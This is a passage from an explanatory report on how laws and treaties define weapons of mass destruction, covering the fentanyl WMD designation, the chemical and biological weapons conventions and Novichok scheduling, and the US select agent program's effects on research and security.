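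Critics of the fentanyl designation held a range of political views. Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) quoted Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the libertarian Cato Institute, who rejected the idea that smugglers meeting market demand were committing an act of war. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) warned of militarized policing and abusive military action. Andrew McCarthy, a conservative writer and former terrorism prosecutor, argued in *National Review* that the designation was meant to support Trump's case for using force against traffickers. He found it hard to see how it was relevant to the seas around Venezuela, since fentanyl does not come from there.

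A president might still try to use it that way. Del Terzo and Dunne recall that in 2018 the executive branch cited the threat of chemical weapons to justify striking Syria without a vote in Congress. Anthony Clark Arend, who teaches international law at Georgetown University, told Jacobson that the order "has absolutely no meaning" in his field, because selling drugs is not an armed attack.

Brookings was more concerned about what might happen in the United States. WMD plots are very rare and fentanyl sales happen constantly, so federal agents could not treat every sale as they would a plot to set off a radiological weapon. Fear of a WMD charge might also stop people from calling an ambulance when a friend overdoses, whether or not a court would uphold the charge.

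### What followed

Federal prosecutors continued to bring ordinary drug charges. In April 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported a Nevada indictment for distributing fentanyl and methamphetamine and for money laundering. That September a grand jury in Minnesota charged three men with conspiring to distribute 40 grams or more of fentanyl, according to the DEA's *Three Defendants Charged with Fentanyl Trafficking* (2026). Forty grams is the threshold in the drug laws for a five-year minimum sentence. A prosecutor can prove that amount with a laboratory report and a scale, without having to persuade a jury that a pill is a weapon. If there has been a section 2332a charge against a fentanyl dealer, a deployment under section 282 or a court ruling on the designation since the order, it has attracted little notice.

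The terrorist designation has had more effect in court than the WMD label. A federal grand jury in Ohio indicted two Chinese chemical firms and six Chinese citizens on charges of conspiring to supply ingredients for fentanyl and attempting to support a designated foreign terrorist organization. The Bureau's *US Indictment Says China's Fentanyl Suppliers Engineered Addiction Through Cartels* described the terrorism allegation as the first against Chinese chemical suppliers. Congress has given the secretary of state power to designate terrorist organizations and has made it a crime to support designated groups. No comparable statute lets a president add a substance to the criminal definition of a WMD.

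Congress could change that definition itself, but the bill closest to Trump's order would not do so. Representative Lauren Boebert's Fentanyl is a WMD Act would direct the Homeland Security office to treat illicit fentanyl as a WMD in its own work. PolicySoup's *Fentanyl is a WMD Act* summarizes the bill as a single directive with no new criminal penalties or funding. Boebert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it was still in a House subcommittee in mid-2026. Bills of the same name failed in the two previous Congresses.

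Another fentanyl bill, the Measuring Illicit Fentanyl Trafficking Act, got further. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Rep. Michael McCaul's office's *McCaul Speaks in Support of Bill to Combat Illicit Fentanyl Trafficking* (2026), and the full House later passed it. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to share information better and to measure how well it detects and seizes fentanyl, neither of which requires classifying the drug as a WMD.

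## How can a definition cover a weapon that nobody has made yet?

The dispute over fentanyl involved an old drug and definitions that Congress had written with other things in mind. Drafters have a different problem when a weapon doesn't exist yet, because they can't name or measure it. The United Nations definition of 1948 covers future weapons by comparing their effects with those of known ones. The definitions in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 instead depend on the intended use of a germ or chemical.

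### Weapons of comparable effect

*New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, cites the 1948 clause on weapons "comparable in destructive effect" as early evidence that governments expected new types to appear. In 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the General Assembly a draft agreement that would ban developing or manufacturing any new type of weapon of mass destruction. A UN resolution text that year called for the disarmament conference in Geneva to work out the wording with government experts.

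Supporters of acting early argued that governments give up a weapon more easily before their armies have paid for it and planned around it. Western governments preferred to negotiate a separate treaty on each new weapon once somebody could describe it. Negotiators can define a known weapon precisely and design inspections for it. Under a ban on all new types, inspectors would have nothing specific to look for, and scientists could not easily tell which research was illegal.

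The Soviet draft never became a treaty, and the Western approach had little more success. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but the Geneva talks failed to produce one. Radiological weapons weren't new in the legal sense, since the 1948 list names them. In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on prohibiting their use by 164 votes to 4, with Russia voting against.

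The general ban continues as a resolution that Belarus sponsors. In early November 2026 it won 177 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to a report in the Belarusian state newspaper SB News, *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. Governments can easily support the resolution because it does not identify any weapon that they would have to give up.

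The wording of the 1948 clause partly explains this record. The listed weapons differ so much in power that a new weapon could be comparable to a chemical shell but far weaker than an atomic bomb. The commission did not specify which comparison counts or who should make it. Before a weapon exists, other governments have to guess at its effects because the research is secret. Once it exists, its owner has a strong reason to dispute their estimate. The clause could still matter under the Outer Space Treaty, whose ban on WMD in orbit would cover future weapons that fit the clause. But a government accused of breaking the ban could reply that its device was less destructive than the listed weapons.

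### Weapons by purpose

The two later conventions avoid this comparison. Article I of the BWC bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that cannot be justified for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The same test would apply, without any amendment, to a germ that somebody engineers next year.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a very large secret biological weapons program, which Russia's president acknowledged 20 years later. The treaty's definition covered the whole program, but the treaty has no inspectorate, and no outside official had the right to look for the program.

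The CWC combines a similar test with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes on its website, defines a toxic chemical as one that "through its chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That includes chlorine, many pesticides and a good number of medicines. Every such chemical, and every precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

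1. Its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits. Permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.
2. The types and quantities fit that purpose.

Suppose a city waterworks keeps a few weeks' supply of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Chlorine is toxic, but the supply is lawful because its purpose is peaceful and the amount fits that purpose. A 50-year supply would be unlawful because it is far more than the waterworks needs, and any amount of nerve agent would be unlawful because a waterworks has no use for it. Chlorine becomes a weapon when someone uses it to poison people, as OPCW investigators found the Syrian air force had done.

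According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines only permitted purposes, so prohibition is the default for anything the drafters did not foresee. Shells and other devices designed specifically to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons in their own right, so a government cannot escape the definition by storing the shells and the chemicals separately.

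Open wording like this leaves some questions for later. The treaty lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. It was less clear whether police could use drugs that act on the brain, as Russian forces did during the 2002 Moscow theater siege. Article II doesn't name such drugs. It took until 2021 for the treaty's members to vote that spraying them as an aerosol is not legitimate law enforcement.

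The test also covers only harm by toxicity. A new chemical falls under the CWC and a new germ under the BWC, but a weapon based on an unfamiliar physical principle would fall under neither, and governments still have only the 1948 clause to cover it.

### What the schedules are for

Inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, because most factories and many homes contain one. The CWC therefore has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that governments must declare and the OPCW may check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with substantial peaceful uses, and industry uses those in Schedule 3 on a large scale.

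Governments must describe the facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals and declare the planned work in advance every year (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. The criteria for adding a chemical to Schedule 1 include whether anyone has made or used it as a weapon and whether its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical (OPCW, *Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

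The schedules don't determine what is illegal. A chemical that isn't on any of them is still a weapon if its holder intends to poison someone with it.

### The agent that was on no list

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess, a woman in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same agent. She died in July. Britain accused Russia, which denied any part in the attack.

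The agent used in Salisbury was a Novichok, one of a group whose name means "newcomer" in Russian. Former scientists in the Soviet program say its chemists began developing the group in the 1970s, the decade when Gromyko proposed his ban on new weapons. The agent was not on any schedule when it was used. Schedule 1 left out the whole group, although a family description in Schedule 2 already covered some of its members. The purpose test had covered all of them since the treaty took effect.

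Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty talks to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of nerve agent. Publishing a list of dangerous things also informs people who might misuse them. The drafters could leave Novichoks off Schedule 1 without making it legal to use them as weapons.

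After the Salisbury poisoning, the secrecy had less value. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on October 16, 2018, to add two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia offered a rival package of five narrower entries. The OPCW's staff thought one of these, a group of chemicals, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Executive Council rejected the package. Russia then blocked the joint proposal with a formal objection.

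Russia and the states behind the joint proposal disagreed about how wide an entry should be. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) cites an estimate that the two families in the joint proposal could cover about 300 billion molecules, or more if certain variants count. Russia complained that some of these might not be very toxic and that the two families might still leave out other dangerous agents. Its own versions of the same families covered seven molecules in total. A narrow entry restricts fewer chemists doing legitimate work, but a weapon maker can get around it with a small change to the molecule, as drug traffickers do with drug schedules.

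Russia eventually dropped the disputed group, and on November 27, 2019, the treaty's members adopted the rest of its package along with the joint proposal. These were the first changes to the schedules. They took effect 27 months after the attack on the Skripals, on June 7, 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

Listing the Novichok agents did not require governments to declare facilities they had already dismantled, including the center at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichok research began. Russia had announced in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, that it would demolish the site.

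In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent with features of several of the newly listed chemicals, but the molecule was on no schedule. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW during the negotiations, concludes that no list can be complete. Before the Navalny case, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended more entries, including a wider version of one that covers only a single molecule. Wider entries would have given inspectors more to check, but the treaty already banned the poisoning, even with an unlisted chemical.

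### The cost of a broad definition

The purpose test is so broad that almost any deliberate poisoning meets it. Governments that join the CWC must make its prohibitions part of their criminal law, and in 1998 Congress did so by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word into a federal statute. Prosecutors used that statute to charge Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, with using a chemical weapon. Bond had learned that her husband was the father of a former friend's child, and had spread an irritant on the friend's doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Bond pleaded guilty, kept the right to appeal and was sentenced to six years in prison.

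All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 2014 that her conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about the definition. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states. States normally punish assaults, and he would not assume that Congress had meant to take over such cases unless it had made that clear. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute clearly covered Bond, but he would have ruled that Congress had no power to go so far. The New York Times observed that Roberts's narrow reading let the Court avoid deciding how much power a treaty gives Congress.

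Scalia's reading fit the text better. Bond's chemicals were toxic and her purpose wasn't peaceful, and the definition requires nothing else. Roberts's reading gave a sensible result, but it relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which the treaty's drafters had deliberately abandoned. Ordinary meaning is also a poor guide to new weapons, because people think of the ones they have already heard of.

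The outward act can reveal little about a chemical attack. British investigators concluded that the Salisbury attackers had put Novichok on the handle of Skripal's front door, and Bond had put her irritant on a doorknob too. The two cases differ in how toxic the chemical was and in who, by Britain's account, was behind the attack, but neither factor appears in Article II. A court that follows Roberts could still call the Salisbury agent a chemical weapon, but only by judging how serious the attack was.

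### A broad ban and a narrow list

Because the CWC's ban doesn't depend on its schedules, mistakes in the schedules do limited harm. If a chemical is missing, its makers escape routine checks but still can't lawfully use it as a weapon. If a broad entry includes a harmless chemical, its maker has to fill in forms and perhaps receive inspectors, but has committed no crime. In 2023 a United Nations committee could condemn the use of a toxic chemical against Navalny without proof that the chemical was on a list.

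Officials can also check whether the schedules cover a chemical without knowing what anyone intends to do with it, though this is not always easy. Kelle notes that a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but a customs officer probably cannot. Chemists have proposed software to do the matching, but the treaty's members would first have to agree on which tools to trust.

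For unlisted chemicals, and for listed ones with peaceful uses, the law depends on intent. The rule on types and quantities helps because it can be applied by checking what someone has stored, without having to prove what they intend. A government with tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly claim to need it for medical research. The rule is much less useful against an assassination, where the amount of poison is too small to reveal intent.

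An investigator must then show who used the chemical and why, often when the accused government controls the evidence. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used a treaty procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address their questions. The treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection on another's territory, but Kelle doubted that this could settle who was responsible, and no government asked for one. He recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the purpose test at their May 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

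## What has the US list of dangerous organisms done to research and security?

American law on dangerous germs, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, combines a purpose test with a list. Under the purpose test, a person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The list names the select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the federal government regulates. A mistake in this list can matter more than one in the treaty's schedules, where errors mostly affect who has to file paperwork. A scientist who knowingly keeps a listed organism without registering commits a crime, even if she wants it only for vaccine research.

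### From a mail order to a registry

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, recounts that Harris used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. By the time the supplier shipped the vials, Harris had phoned to complain about the delay, and his description of his planned experiments had made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud, since no law stopped a private citizen from buying plague bacteria.

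Officials at the National Security Council then reviewed the existing rules. They found several that restricted dangerous plant and animal pathogens to qualified laboratories, but none that did the same for human pathogens. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that drafted a solution, and Congress put it into the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The Act required the Department of Health and Human Services to list agents that could pose a severe threat to public health. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC.

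This would have stopped Harris, but it covered only transfers. In the fall of 2001, anthrax spores mailed to news organizations and senators infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked the CDC for the names of all laboratories that held anthrax, particularly the strain used in the letters. The CDC's records were probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept the bacterium since before 1997 and never sent it anywhere had not needed to register.

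Congress extended the law to possession in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 created the purpose test and barred several categories of people from holding select agents. It exempted germs in their natural setting, so a landowner does not commit a crime by having a plague-infected rodent on the property. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory that held a listed agent to register. It also gave the Department of Agriculture its own list, for diseases of animals and plants.

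### What listing involves

The 1996 Act set three criteria for human pathogens: how infection affects health, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether effective vaccines and treatments exist. The first committee also considered whether anyone had made the agent into a weapon. It chose its 42 agents and toxins from a list that the Australia Group, an informal group of governments, had drawn up for export controls. The Department of Agriculture also considers economic damage and trade, so some animal diseases are on the list mainly because an outbreak would be ruinous for farmers. By 2015 the combined list had 65 entries.

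Officials therefore weigh the danger once, when they decide whether to list an organism. After that a laboratory only has to check its freezer against the names. Listing creates several duties:

- The laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, appoint a responsible official, write safety and security plans and accept inspections.
- Each person with access must have a legitimate need for it and pass a check by the Justice Department based on fingerprints and other records.
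- The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval for transfers and report any theft, loss or release.

The check excludes people with a serious criminal conviction, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people with a dishonorable discharge from the military. It also excludes most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. Greenberger (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories* that the law allowed no exemptions or appeals, and that medical research institutions blamed the law for keeping out useful foreign scientists. At the end of 2012, the program covered over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 people.

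Inventory rules have caused particular trouble. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, said researchers had to record precise volumes even when they moved a few drops between containers. In 2015 a White House committee recommended that inspectors ask laboratories to account for vials and plates, but not for the amount of bacteria or virus inside them. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) quotes the committee's view that such records are part of responsible conduct, although they cannot prove or disprove a theft. Toxins are different because they do not reproduce, so a missing quantity can be evidence of theft.

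The regulations also exclude some weakened or less harmful strains. Bird flu is on the list, but its low-pathogenic strains are not. The veterinary entry for Newcastle disease, which affects poultry, covers strains based on either a laboratory test score or a gene sequence typical of virulent strains. Under the regulation, failing to find such a sequence does not show that a strain is harmless, so a laboratory cannot use its absence to show that the strain is exempt.

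### Tier 1 and the two-year review

At first the same security rules applied to every select agent, from the smallpox virus to pathogens that rarely kill. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers to the government, recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. President Barack Obama divided it in July 2010 with an executive order that created Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. A federal panel picked 13 agents for the tier, including those that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola.

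The extra rules took effect after CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) revised the regulations that October. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also hold annual briefings on insider threats, offer an occupational health program and meet stricter standards for barriers, alarms and visitors. In principle, dividing the list lets regulators supervise a moderately dangerous organism without treating it like smallpox.

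In practice, the agencies have moved slowly. Since 2002 the law has required them to review the list at least every two years. The latest review began with a notice in March 2020, according to APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, and it produced new rules in December 2024. Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes the result, which took effect on January 16, 2025:

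- The agencies removed five agents: African horse sickness virus, a plant disease and three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that people can catch from livestock.
- They moved Nipah virus into Tier 1.
- They kept the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin in Tier 1, although they had proposed to take them out.

In January 2016, the agencies had already proposed removing the plant disease and two of the *Brucella* species, so researchers waited nine years for the change. Other reforms are still pending. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) covers only the list and leaves the safety and security changes proposed alongside it to a separate rule.

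According to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the list, the agencies have changed the membership of Tier 1 only twice since they created it, adding an agent both times. The paper calls the system a "regulatory one-way street" because the government has never published criteria for removing an agent from the list or from Tier 1. Incentives probably also discourage removal, because officials would take the blame if someone misused an organism they had removed, while researchers carry most of the burden of keeping it listed.

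### When a name is not precise enough

A list of names works best when everyone agrees on what each name covers. Species names are not always clear enough for this, because strains of one species can differ greatly in the harm they do and biologists revise names. The 2024 rules, for example, changed the entry "Ebola virus" to the genus *Ebolavirus*. Laboratories have also found listed organisms in their freezers under outdated names.

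In 2004 Congress tried to define smallpox more exactly when it made unauthorized production or possession of the virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The statute defined the virus as one that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of the main smallpox strain that contains "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence". Genetic similarity is a much weaker proxy for danger than the 20 percent enrichment threshold for highly enriched uranium, since a small genetic difference can separate a deadly virus from a mild one. The virus used in smallpox vaccine is a close relative of smallpox. The word "derivative" presumably keeps it outside the crime, but a vaccine researcher facing a possible 25-year sentence would want written confirmation. The biosecurity advisory board recommended in 2006 that Congress repeal the provision, arguing that sequence similarity alone could not meaningfully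 define an agent.

In its 2010 report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a National Academies committee considered whether genetic sequences could replace names throughout the list. The committee thought nobody could reliably predict, then or in the foreseeable future, whether an organism would be dangerous from an unfamiliar sequence alone, because the harm an organism does depends on the host and on many genes acting together. But it thought it was feasible to identify whether a sequence belongs with an organism that experts have already judged dangerous. Software could compare a new sequence with known examples of listed organisms and their unlisted relatives, and assign it to the closest group. Officials would still decide what to list, but laboratories and companies that make DNA could tell more clearly which sequences the list covers.

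The committee also suggested a "yellow flag" for sequences that deserve attention but do not belong to a listed organism. A flag would prompt a closer look but would not make anyone criminally liable.

The current list covers only some genetic material. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, explains that the list applies to nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus and to those that encode the toxic forms of listed toxins. For viruses this means whole genomes, so the article criticizes the program for leaving out shorter sequences of concern.

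Some organisms are left off the list because listing them would be impractical. The virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak is a select agent, but its relative that caused the Covid-19 pandemic is not. Thousands of laboratories needed to work on the pandemic virus at once, and a registry would have done little to control a virus already infecting people worldwide. In two cases, the CDC added entries after research had made them necessary. In 2005 it listed the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in the same month that scientists announced they had rebuilt it, and in 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses.

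The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* describes the program's focus on a small list as an example of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The criticism applies to any list, but especially to lists of germs. The largest bioterrorist attack in American history, by number of people made ill, used salmonella, which has never been a select agent. Members of a religious cult in Oregon sickened 751 people with it in 1984.

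### Counting papers per million dollars

Scientists warned from the start that the laws would drive researchers away. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the most thorough test of that prediction. The study counted the papers published on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, along with their authors and the institutions that worked together. For comparison, it used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. It also matched the papers to federal research grants, using two databases of government funding, to calculate how many papers each million dollars produced.

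Many of the harms scientists had predicted did not appear. Both fields published more papers each year after 2002 and attracted more new authors, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. More institutions took part and collaborated more. Dias and colleagues found no sign that research had shrunk to a few large "gatekeeper" laboratories, as some critics had expected. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) adds that the US Army, which might have been expected to become more secretive, collaborated more than before.

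Authors entered and left select agent research faster than *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that many of those who left were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. If so, the turnover would partly reflect how many newcomers the field had attracted.

Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax. The decline occurred only in studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria, which is odd if the law was the cause, because it restricted those studies least. Laboratories may have avoided anything connected with anthrax for fear of breaking a rule, or foreign partners may have lost interest for other reasons. Casman told Grant that the laws had "inhibited" international collaboration, which is a broader claim than the Ebola figures support.

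The largest effect was on cost. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 in federal grants before 2002 and $333,000 afterwards. *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive. Adjusted for that general rise, the cost per paper increased about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

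Paperwork and security could explain part of this. Researchers told Casman that some projects took twice as long, and that money for experiments went to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months to start training in a lower-security one. But the Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so her experience overstates what the list alone requires.

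But funding rose sharply at the same time as the laws came in. Greenberger reported that biodefense research funding at the National Institutes of Health grew from $25 million in 2001 to $1.7 billion in 2005. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* put the figures for the institute that handled most of this money at $270 million in fiscal 2002 and at least $1.5 billion in 2003. If funding for a field rises tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80 percent, even without any new rules. A sudden increase in funding could easily have this effect, since new money pays first for buildings, staff and animals, and the papers appear years later. Some of the biodefense money also went to developing vaccines and drugs, which yields fewer papers than basic research.

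The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not remove this problem. It accounts for trends that affected all microbiology, but *Klebsiella* had no comparable surge in funding. A better comparison would be a listed organism that received little of the new money, such as one of the plant diseases, or an unlisted one that received a lot. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft. Morse lists other possible causes, including the rising price of laboratory animals and universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The study shows that each dollar bought less anthrax research after 2002, but not how much of the drop the list caused.

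Other evidence on cost has its own weaknesses. Before the rule took effect, officials estimated that it would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year (reported in Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*). In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with scientists, safety officers and public health laboratories. It found institutions that had given up select agent work because of the expense of security and staff vetting, but the interviews were too few to estimate how common this was.

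### Prosecutions and destroyed collections

Criminal charges can harm researchers who avoid prison and fines. Prosecutors charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, under the PATRIOT Act for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He avoided the possible prison sentence and large fines, but Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that the episode left him with a record that could end his hopes of a military career.

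The case of Thomas Butler, a respected plague researcher at Texas Tech University, alarmed scientists more. In January 2003 he told his university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew it and said investigators had misled him into signing. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offenses. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the other charges about plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Of these, 44 concerned payments from drug companies that he had not shared with the university, and three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required export permit. He received a two-year prison sentence and lost his career.

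Butler's supporters saw the financial charges as punishment for a false alarm. A defender of the prosecution could reply that the jury heard the evidence and that sending plague by courier without a permit is serious. Butler was convicted under export, shipping and fraud laws, not under the select agent rules. But scientists deciding whether to report a missing vial may not notice the distinction, and the system relies on their reports.

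Some laboratories destroyed their collections of listed organisms because they worried about complying with the rules. According to the National Academies, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale documented numerous such losses, including samples that can't be replaced. Hospital laboratories also routinely destroy listed organisms from new patients because they can't afford to transfer them legally. Microbes evolve, so researchers left with old strains may miss changes that matter for treatment.

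Morse doubts that the regulations explain all of this. The program tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and nobody knows how many were already being lost because laboratories had no money to maintain them. Fear of the organisms also played a part. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, before Congress had passed any law on possession.

### Insiders and live anthrax

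Harris was an outsider who lied to get plague, and the registry is well designed to stop people like him. But the FBI concluded that an insider sent the 2001 anthrax letters. It identified him as Bruce Ivins, who had worked for about 30 years at the Army institute that later employed Hensley. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to court. A National Academies review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Greenberger thought there was very strong forensic evidence that an insider had taken anthrax from the Army laboratory, whether or not it was Ivins.

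If the FBI was right, the checks that Congress introduced in 2001 and 2002 would probably not have stopped the attack. They screen for people in fixed categories, such as convicted felons, and a scientist with a long record of government service is unlikely to be in one. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 are meant to address this by replacing a list of disqualifying facts with a supervisor's continuing judgment of a colleague. This can pick up more, but it is more expensive and intrusive. Berger and colleagues found that the cost of such vetting was among the reasons institutions left the field.

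The list also did little to prevent one of the program's worst known safety failures. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, a registered Army laboratory in Utah that had been shipping supposedly dead spores for more than a decade. The Scientist reported that 86 laboratories had mistakenly received live spores, and later counts were higher. Nobody fell ill, though some workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

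The regulations do not cover dead anthrax, and Dugway decided for itself whether its spores were dead. Its method did not always kill them, and its tests did not always detect the survivors. As a result, many unregistered laboratories without the required security had a Tier 1 agent and did not know it. Checking the list would not have caught the error, because the packages were labeled with the right organism but wrongly described as dead. In January 2016 the agencies proposed requiring laboratories to use a validated method before treating an agent as dead, and they adopted the requirement a year later.

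### Whether the list has prevented harm

The best direct evidence comes from the reports that laboratories must file after an incident. Morse cites a review of 727 reports from 2004 to 2010, none of which concerned a theft. Laboratories reported 88 losses, but investigators confirmed only one, a shipment that the FBI believed a courier company had accidentally destroyed. There were 3,412 approved transfers in the same period.

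This is a good record, but there is nothing to compare it with, because laboratories did not have to report thefts from their freezers before the law changed. An insider who took a small sample would be unlikely to report the theft, and the inventory might not reveal it. The absence of a second anthrax attack since 2001 is also weak evidence, because such attacks were extremely rare before the list existed.

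The list does make some ways of obtaining dangerous organisms harder. A private citizen who tried to repeat Harris's order today would need a registration and a background check, and a supplier that sent him plague without them would be breaking the law. The benefit is smaller for organisms that occur in nature. Casadevall and David Relman accept that controls matter for viruses such as smallpox that no longer circulate, but warn that the list may create a false sense of security about the rest.

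Punishing attackers also doesn't depend much on the list. Several people have mailed ricin, a listed toxin, to presidents and other officials, and prosecutors have convicted them under the general ban on biological weapons, which would have covered an unlisted toxin too.

Researchers mostly support the system. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part. Their support carries some weight because they bear the burden of the rules, although scientists who had already left the field may have been less enthusiastic.

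The registry is also incomplete, which its designers could not easily have prevented. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) summarizes a federal notice that lists at least 100 discoveries since 2003 of select agents in places not registered to hold them. Some belonged to scientists who had left, and others had sat unused since before the regulations existed. In the best-known case, in July 2014, a worker found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. Until now, laboratories have reported such finds on a form meant for thefts, losses and releases. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a separate form for discoveries and a requirement to report them immediately. It accepted public comments until November 9.

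## Why did the rules on risky biology experiments move from lists to outcomes?

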